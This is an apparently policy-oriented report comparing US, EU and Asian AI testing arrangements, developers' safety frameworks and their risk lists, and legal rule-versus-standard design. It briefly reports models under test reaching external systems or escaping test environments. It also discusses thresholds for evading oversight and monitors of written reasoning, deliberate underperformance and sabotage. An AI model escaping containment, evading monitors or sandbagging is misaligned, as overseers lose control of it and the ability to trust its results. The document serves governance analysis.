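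In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new directives, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing these models measures how much they could help someone who had bypassed the filters or stolen the weights.

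By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements. The tests involve TRAINS, a task force that includes several other agencies. When the government set it up in November 2024, its stated domains included CAISI's three as well as nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the evaluations covered any of these domains.

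### The June order and the September Accord

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a second channel for testing that CAISI does not run. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The head of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

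Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Some accounts, such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), count the 30 days back from public release, which would start the review later if the partners got the model first. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey calls the cut a minor win for the industry. The cut is a substantial loss for testers. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, which is roughly what the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, but a large uplift study can take longer.

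Cyber capability is the only trigger for the 30-day framework. A new model that is mediocre at hacking but can guide a novice through making a virus would therefore not be a covered frontier model, and the framework would not apply to it. CAISI might still test the model for biological risk under its own agreements, if the developer has signed one.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. After the June withdrawal, companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

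The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, covers more risks than the order but gives the government no tests to run. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
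- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and companies should also prevent their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached external systems or went beyond their test environments. The Accord therefore restores some of the attention to loss of control that CAISI's mandate lacks. However, its external auditors assess whether a company's controls work, so they could approve a well-run monitoring system without measuring for themselves how much the model helps a would-be attacker.

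In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027.

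| US arrangement | Domains made public | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's mandate and agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models | Detailed terms of the agreements, and any further domains they cover |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber | The benchmarks and the threshold, which are classified |
| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; alignment; unintended hacking | Each company's tests and audit results, which it has no duty under the Accord to publish |

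Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker could learn from a published biological test which steps matter. Keeping the list of tested domains secret is harder to justify. The public already knows that the government tests whether AI can help with chemical weapons, and an attacker would gain little from learning whether it also tests for help with nuclear weapons.

### The EU's six lots

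The AI Office has stronger powers than either institute, but it had to buy much of the expertise it needed to use them. In spring 2025 it announced a tender for technical help in six lots, with a planned total value of €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

| Lot | Planned sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | 22% |
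| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | 12% |

The Commission opened the call on 10 July 2025, the day the final Code appeared. By then the call's estimated value had risen slightly to €9.33 million, according to a procurement listing, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

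The first four lots match the Code's mandatory risks. The fifth covers other subjects, such as bias, discrimination, threats to freedom of speech and effects on health. The sixth pays for software and computing infrastructure to test AI agents on complex tasks, which any of the other five may need.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the work in the five risk lots, though its extent varies by lot. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They build new evaluations that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public ones into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also run red-teaming and uplift studies on request and brief officials on new models and incidents.

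Two of these products, a private test and the AI Office's own thresholds, could change the office's position considerably. A private test is harder to game because a developer cannot train a model on questions the developer has never seen. The office could compare its own thresholds with the risk tiers that providers write for themselves under the Code.

The fifth lot could also help when a provider has concluded that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, so the office could check that conclusion, perhaps with a test the contractor had already built. But if the office took the strict view that only capability-specific risks count, it would have trouble using the results to order any change.

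The CBRN contract went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three subcontractors, including GovAI. It runs for three years (FAR.AI Staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). If the budget stayed near the planned €1.8 million, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year. The UK budgeted £950,000 for 12 months of work on chemistry and biology alone, so the EU would be spending less per year to cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon.

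Governments also draw on the same small group of specialists. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, and FAR.AI is a subcontractor on the manipulation lot as well. This saves time and may make results easier to compare, but a danger one team overlooks could be missing from the tests on both sides of the Atlantic.

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission had to negotiate for access, much as the British and Americans do. PPC Land reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The Commission can now also call on the Scientific Panel, whose independent experts it appointed that month. They advise on enforcement and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

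At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed initial work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation together with sociotechnical risks, CBRN, and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the panel had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models. The areas closely follow the tender's lots, so both the AI Office's budget and its scientific advice now cover sociotechnical risks. These risks may still get less attention because they share an area with manipulation, which is mandatory under the Code.

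### Japan, Singapore, Korea and the joint tests

The Asian institutes have continued to consider more everyday harms. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government technology agency. Its evaluation guide has ten headings, including fairness, privacy, misinformation and explainability. It mainly helps companies test their own systems.

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists Singapore with Britain and the United States among the first countries to set up a national body to evaluate AI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at a university research centre since 2024, has taken a particular interest in how models behave in Asian languages. Korea opened an institute at a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives that institute a basis in statute, which the British and American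 ones lack. A minister could still redirect the institute's work but would find the institute itself harder to abolish.

These bodies belong to an international network that also includes the UK, the US and the EU. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and about a year later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run several joint tests. In one, they gave models the same harmful requests in ten languages, on subjects including privacy and crime. In another, in July 2025, they tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked personal information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks.

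The joint tests do not produce a verdict that could delay a release, because they were meant to improve testing methods. For example, a translated test can make a model look safer than it is because the grading software misreads a harmful answer in Telugu. National institutes need to know about such errors whatever their mandates cover. The joint tests also let countries with broad and narrow lists of risks work together, since they can agree on how to measure fraud or privacy without agreeing on how much either matters.

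### Who tests for bias?

The best argument for a security mandate is that only governments can run some tests. DSIT pointed out in 2023 that national security evaluations require very sensitive knowledge. A university can test a chatbot for bias by sending it thousands of job applications with different names and comparing the answers, but it can't check advice on nerve agents against classified data. Qualified staff are also scarce, so time a government institute spends testing for bias leaves less time for the tests only it can run.

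There is also a political argument for limiting the institutes to security testing. Few politicians object to testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon. When Lutnick announced CAISI, however, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". If an institute judged whether chatbots were fair or too permissive, whichever party disliked its findings would target it, and it might lose its funding for weapons tests as well.

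Critics of the British change accepted that security mattered but asked who would deal with other AI risks. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle through its testing institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

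Kyle answered that other programmes in the ministry deal with bias. He pointed in particular to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination, and to work on AI assurance, which promotes responsible adoption of AI across the economy. Neither is an obvious replacement for a tester with access to a model before release. The founding document had also proposed studying social harms after deployment, using usage data and incident reports. Academics who test a public chatbot usually have no access to those data. They can show that a model treats two invented applicants differently, but they cannot tell how many real applicants it has affected.

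The need for secret knowledge is a good reason to put weapons and hacking first, but not to give bias nothing, especially as the EU planned to cover all its sociotechnical risks for €1.2 million. In Britain, a second public body could test for bias, which would also protect the institute from quarrels about fairness and free speech. That body would need its own agreements with developers, who have less reason to sign them for a test that could expose them to discrimination claims than for one that helps keep their models away from terrorists.

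## Developers' own lists compared with each other and with the law

Government institutes cannot test every new model, and much of the testing therefore follows lists of risks that developers write in their own safety frameworks. Nearly all of these lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differ more on loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation, and none of the leading developers sets a threshold for discrimination. EU and California law has added entries to the lists since 2025, but a company can list a risk without saying what level of it would be too high.

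### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to write frameworks of their own. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

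The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments did not specify which risks counted as severe, so each company chose its own. No public body enforces the commitments.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed in Seoul but were not among the twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists no framework for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

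### Risks with thresholds and risks under study

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), High calls for security controls and safeguards against misuse or misalignment, and Critical can halt development.

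OpenAI also has five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI thinks these could cause severe harm, but they do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and no test result for them would trigger a safeguard.

A tracked threshold can matter before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

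Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research and development. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has set out both what it plans to do at each threshold and what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide measures. For known weapons, its own plan includes filters, access controls and red-teaming. Crossing the threshold for misaligned AI commits Anthropic more to disclosure than to any particular safeguard, because it mainly plans to describe its models' capabilities, the monitoring and the remaining risk in public Risk Reports every three to six months.

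Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. Before Google externally releases a model that reaches one of these levels, it must prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. This version also introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels". One covers CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, and the other covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight. Google may still accept the risk of misuse at either level, partly because other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards.

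The other developers have shorter lists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares several frameworks with the Code, including Meta's version 1.1 (14 July 2025) and xAI's framework (20 August 2025). Meta's covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, while xAI's covers malicious use and loss of control. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 tracks CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and "advanced autonomy", which includes the ability to do AI research. Amazon's framework from the same month tracks CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. All four companies may have revised their lists since.

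### How legal lists enter company documents

Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document from its voluntary policy. It published this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said then that the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 it had added harmful manipulation, so the framework covered all four of the Code's risks. The voluntary policy still has no entry for manipulation.

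The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. An incident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under California law but not under the voluntary policy.

This separation may affect enforcement because SB 53's penalties for broken promises apply to the compliance framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy probably carries no penalty under the law. Anthropic revised the voluntary policy four times between late February and July 2026. It keeps a public changelog, but it would also have had to justify material changes publicly if the policy had been its legal framework.

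OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) explained at the release that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for internal practices that go beyond the law.

Combining the laws changed some of the categories. OpenAI adds California's clause on crimes that a model commits on its own to the Code's definition of loss of control. California lists those crimes separately from evasion of control. OpenAI's document therefore treats an agent's unsupervised theft of money as loss of control, even if the user wanted the money.

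OpenAI also mentions California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its definition of systemic risk, but as examples rather than limits. Election interference can therefore count as a systemic risk for OpenAI, although it would normally fall outside California's definition.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the EU's enforcement powers began, describes how the company meets the Code. It cites both of the company's frameworks, the company's system cards and its work with the British and American institutes. Of the four mandatory risks, it discusses only cybersecurity, describing how OpenAI gives European defenders access to its most capable models. Readers have to consult the Frontier Governance Framework to learn how OpenAI handles manipulation.

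Google DeepMind has a single framework instead. Its domains are similar to the Code's, though it does not copy the Code's definitions, and it uses the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities". The company's model reports follow the same domains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical level and the tracked level in its CBRN chapter.

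METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also adopts the Code's four risks. METR wrote it for a hypothetical company and released it for anyone to use, but it can look like a real company's policy because METR wrote it in the first person plural. In the version last updated on 13 August 2025, the imaginary developer always assesses the four risks and looks for others. It also promises to publish its reasons for including or excluding each risk it considered, which the Code does not expressly require. In November METR added California's requirements and marked which passages came from which law. It also warned that it did not consider the example state of the art or sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

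Companies' lists have shaped the law too. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it described the EU's mandatory frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties to test for four catastrophic risks, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*: biological weapons, large-scale cyber risks, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal includes cyberattack, for which Anthropic's own voluntary policy has no threshold, but leaves out manipulation, which the Code already requires the company to assess.

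### The lists side by side

In the developers' rows, "tracked" means the company has a threshold or tier for the risk, and "mentioned" means it names the risk without one. "Absent" means the list has no entry for the risk. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic combine their voluntary and legal documents. For the UK institute, "tracked" means the risk is in its mandate, and "mentioned" means the institute has studied the subject outside its stated priorities. "Mandatory" means a law, a code or, in China, the filing standard calls on developers to address the risk.

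| List and version | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Discrimination | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic (both documents as of July 2026) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |
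| Meta (July 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked, as autonomy | Tracked, as part of autonomy | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Tracked | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| xAI (August 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Mistral AI (no framework in METR's count of December 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
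| EU Code (July 2025) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mentioned | Mandatory | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| California (September 2025) and New York (March 2026) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China: content standard (in force November 2025) and Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mandatory | Mandatory |
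| UK AI Security Institute (mandate of February 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Tracked |

The word "mandatory" covers different duties. The Code requires companies to assess each risk, California and New York require them to publish how they handle it, and China's standard sets questions and pass marks. The British institute's work on harmful content mainly concerns child sexual abuse material.

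A developer must still follow the law on any risk where its row has an empty cell. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, so they must assess manipulation for any model it covers, though the public may see at most a summary.

Outside their frameworks, developers also do some work on the risks in the last two columns. Anthropic, for example, studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, and tests its models against its usage policy. But its frameworks set no level of discrimination at which it would hold back a model.

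### Same word, different test

Developers that track CBRN risks differ on whom the model would help and what baseline they measure that help against. OpenAI's middle tier covers models that give someone with a basic technical background more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Google DeepMind considers attackers with low to medium resources and compares what they could do with the model to what they could do without generative AI.

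To meet Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, a model must replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as a possible baseline. Those models already gave some help, so a new model adds less when measured against that baseline than against Google's.

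Radiological and nuclear weapons also get less attention than the label "CBRN" suggests. OpenAI includes them in its legal definition, but its middle and top tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that the physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, are high. METR's example leaves both out of its CBRN tier, on the grounds that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that AI cannot supply nuclear material. These are reasonable arguments for testing them less, but the Code requires an assessment of all four kinds of weapon, so a signatory would at least have to make this case to the AI Office.

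OpenAI's lowest cyber tier includes material help with active attacks that use known methods. Claude's help to the intruder in Monterrey would probably have stayed in that tier, because the techniques were familiar. A model reaches the middle tier if it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the top tier if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a single high-level goal. Google has one critical level, for a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale". A tester could not tell from that wording alone which OpenAI tier it matches.

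METR's example of a cyber threshold is much more exact. A model reaches it by solving half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is easy to check, but its usefulness depends on how closely the challenges resemble real attacks.

The tests for loss of control have even less in common. Google asks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's middle tier requires both expert-level work on long tasks and the ability to evade detection, including by people or software that read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's threshold also depends on use. A model crosses it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic effects. The same model could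 be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it as a research assistant inside Anthropic.

xAI uses a far simpler measure. Its framework of August 2025 accepts a model for release if it lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Honesty is relevant to control, but a truthful agent can still break into another company's servers, and a model could pass while lying in 45% of cases.

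Thresholds for automated AI research differ mainly in whether they measure how much AI speeds up researchers or how much it speeds up progress. METR's example sets the threshold at a model that more than doubles the pace of machine learning researchers' work, or that completes half of the realistic projects that take experts eight hours or more. Anthropic's threshold requires AI progress itself to double, plausibly in part because of automation. If companies normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled when the 81-fold gain happens in one year.

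Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily have this effect, since research also depends on other inputs, so a company could pass METR's threshold long before Anthropic's. Anthropic's alternative criterion is a model that can replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Google has a similar level for a model that can replace any of its AI research teams at roughly equal cost. Google may judge this partly from data on its own progress, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

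The gap between naming a risk and testing for it is widest for manipulation. Google DeepMind has an "exploratory" critical level for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that, according to a company representative, Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations with human participants. OpenAI names the risk in its legal document and lists influence operations and election interference as examples, but it sets out no tiers and prefers to watch for such campaigns after release.

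That appears to conflict with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, so the AI Office may have seen tiers that the public has not. But OpenAI writes that it is still at an early stage of developing a way to assess manipulation, and it does not currently estimate that risk's severity or probability.

### Reasons for leaving risks out

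Google DeepMind justifies its short list of risks by their severity. It says it sharpened its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it applies other safeguards before a model reaches those levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). It calls for a lower level of security against manipulation than against automated research because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

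The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include whether it can be measured. OpenAI's argument for monitoring manipulation after release is partly convincing, but monitoring can detect a campaign only once it has begun. Testing a new model with volunteers before release could show whether it is much more persuasive than the last one, and OpenAI could then add safeguards before millions of people use it.

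Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It lists automated AI research separately because faster research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. It also admits that it tests AI research before energy or robotics partly because AI research is easier to assess.

Critics reply that a company that chooses its own risks and definitions can leave out the inconvenient ones. Civil society groups made this complaint when the Code's drafters relied on company frameworks that mostly ignored human rights. Martino Lena's November 2026 article, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, extends the criticism to choices inside the tests. In this view, the AI Office enforces definitions that the providers largely wrote and that outsiders cannot easily compare.

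One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Martino Lena calls the choice defensible, and it errs on the side of caution, but OpenAI's report did not distinguish it from a purely technical decision. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points at which developers make such judgements. Developers would remain free to decide but would have to explain each decision, including decisions about which risks to identify.

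Not every gap between the developers' lists and the law is convenient for the developers. Automated AI research is a very inconvenient risk for AI companies to track, because they depend on it to keep up with their rivals. Five of the developers in the matrix track it, although neither the EU nor California lists it separately. The companies' lists go further than the law here, even if Anthropic's threshold is high.

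The charge is more persuasive for manipulation and discrimination. A strict threshold for either could delay the release of an ordinary chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, whereas monitoring and separate research programmes would not. Both risks are hard to measure, but Google DeepMind has still written a threshold for manipulation. That threshold is loose, because Google's framework does not specify which high-stakes settings count or how large a change in belief would be "substantial".

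## Closed lists and open-ended duties compared

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is loose because someone has to judge, case by case, what counts as a "substantial" change in belief. Lawmakers face a similar choice when deciding which risks a developer must assess. They can name the risks in advance or require the developer to look for whatever risks its model creates.

Legal theorists call a closed list a rule and an open-ended duty a standard. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a ban on driving dangerously fast is a standard. In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation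 comes up often.

By that reasoning, a standard suits frontier AI fairly well. The chairs of the EU Code expected its safety duties to cover only 5 to 15 providers, few enough for officials to consider each model individually, whereas drivers speed millions of times a day. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because if a regulator decides only after a disaster that the company should have looked for the danger, it is too late to prevent the harm.

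### From a closed list to a general duty

Suppose hospitals in several countries use AI agents to order their drugs, and the agents are all built on the same new model. A false report that one antibiotic is contaminated spreads online. The agents all cancel their orders for it on the same morning, and the manufacturer shuts down its production line. Patients die over the following months. Nobody attacked anyone, and the agents did only what the hospitals had authorised.

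| Regime and version | What the text fixes in advance | Does it cover the antibiotic shortage? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | The kinds of conduct and the amount of harm that count | No, because the agents did nothing on the list |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Four mandatory risks, and a procedure for finding others | Only if the provider thinks of it and concludes that it is systemic |
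| Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, DSA (2022) | Four broad groups of risk | Only for a very large platform or search engine that helped spread the false report |
| Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act (version of January 2026) | No specific risks | Yes, if the model meets the act's thresholds |

Article 34 of the DSA combines an open-ended duty with a list of required topics. Very large platforms and search engines must assess any systemic risk that stems from the design, functioning or use of their services, and every assessment must cover four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic discourse and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing, together with gender-based violence. These groups are so broad that a platform could seldom justify leaving out a risk by arguing that it fits none of them, but the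 platform still decides what to examine within each group.

Korea's duty is closer to a pure standard, because Article 32 of its AI law names no specific risks. The current version of the law is Act No. 21311 of 20 January 2026, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's legal database (KLRI, 2026). Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's lifecycle (translated in Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

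A presidential decree limits the duty to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same order of magnitude as California's threshold. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold. The risk condition is somewhat circular, because a company has to know something about its model's dangers before it can tell whether it must look for them.

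In 2026 Korea's science ministry drafted a binding notice that would fill in some of the detail. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the draft in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). The draft defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. BSA notes that Korea's constitution counts equality, privacy, free expression and property among those rights. A model that marked down job applicants for their dialect would therefore probably present a risk under the Korean draft, whereas a signatory of the EU Code could consider the same problem and dismiss it.

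Korea uses a list for a different purpose, to decide which AI products need extra safeguards. The act names ten areas of "high-impact" use, including drinking water, medical devices, and hiring and loan decisions, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Park explains that the ministry's guideline then limited the hiring entry to *fully automated* hiring. Officials said few products other than highly automated cars currently qualify. A company that read only the statute would have thought the act covered far more products, because what a list covers depends on how officials interpret its entries.

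### Why regulators and companies like lists

An official who opens a Model Report can see within minutes whether the provider has left out cyber offence. The AI Office would find it much harder to penalise a provider for leaving out the antibiotic shortage. It would have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, that the risk could spread through the value chain and, if nobody had yet been harmed, that the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

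The provider would reply that nobody had described such a shortage. The AI Office could best answer by citing the Code's appendix on sources of risk, which mentions a model's "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI systems. A provider can't easily call a danger unforeseeable when it has signed a document that describes the mechanism. Even a list of optional examples therefore makes an open duty easier to enforce.

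The certainty of a closed list is also fairer to a company, which knows before release what it has to cover. Under an open-ended duty, a regulator might fine the company for failing to foresee a shortage that no one else had foreseen either, because the shortage would look obvious once patients had died.

Lists also make results easier to compare in principle, because specialists can build a shared test for each named risk. The EU has bought tests for each of the Code's four listed risks. But GovAI found that providers use different methods and baselines even for biological risk, so naming a risk does not by itself make results comparable.

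### Why a list is not enough

Lawmakers can list only the dangers they have heard of. Developers see how a new model behaves months before most officials do, and an open duty obliges them to act on what they see. If an early customer's AI purchasing agents all made the same mistake on the same day, the developer would probably know first. A closed list would let it do nothing about the problem if no entry covered it.

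A list can also limit testing to the risks it names, because a company with a fixed testing budget has good reason to spend it only on those. Even for the named risks, the company may do the minimum, as California's law allows.

The main objection to an open duty is that the company best placed to find a new risk also has the most to lose from finding it. If a provider identifies a fifth systemic risk under the Code, it has to write scenarios, run tests and set acceptance criteria, and it may have to delay the release. It avoids all this work if it fails to notice the risk, and it faces consequences only if someone else notices the omission.

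BSA describes a similar incentive in its comments on the Korean draft. The draft counts an event as a safety accident if a risk materialises because of an AI failure or similar cause. The company must report the accident within 24 hours, describe its first response within seven days of that report and explain the outcome within 15. BSA warns that if companies have to report every risk that materialises, however minor, they may assess fewer risks. BSA is a lobby group that wants lighter rules, and it has no data to support this prediction. But its members include companies that would face this incentive, so the warning deserves some weight.

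BSA proposes defining both "risk" and "safety accident" by specific, severe harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would bring Korea's duty much closer to California's harm threshold and remove most risks to equality and privacy from the search. The ministry could meet the objection and keep those risks in the search by narrowing only the definition of an accident. Companies would then look for a wide range of risks but report only serious events. The EU Code works roughly this way, with a search across five broad types of risk and reporting deadlines for specified serious incidents.

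### What companies have found so far

Very large platforms published their first DSA risk assessments in late 2024. CDT cites an initial analysis that found the platforms focused on risks created by users at the expense of risks from the design of their services, including their algorithms. For example, a platform might explain at length how it removes illegal posts but say little about whether its recommendation system spreads them.

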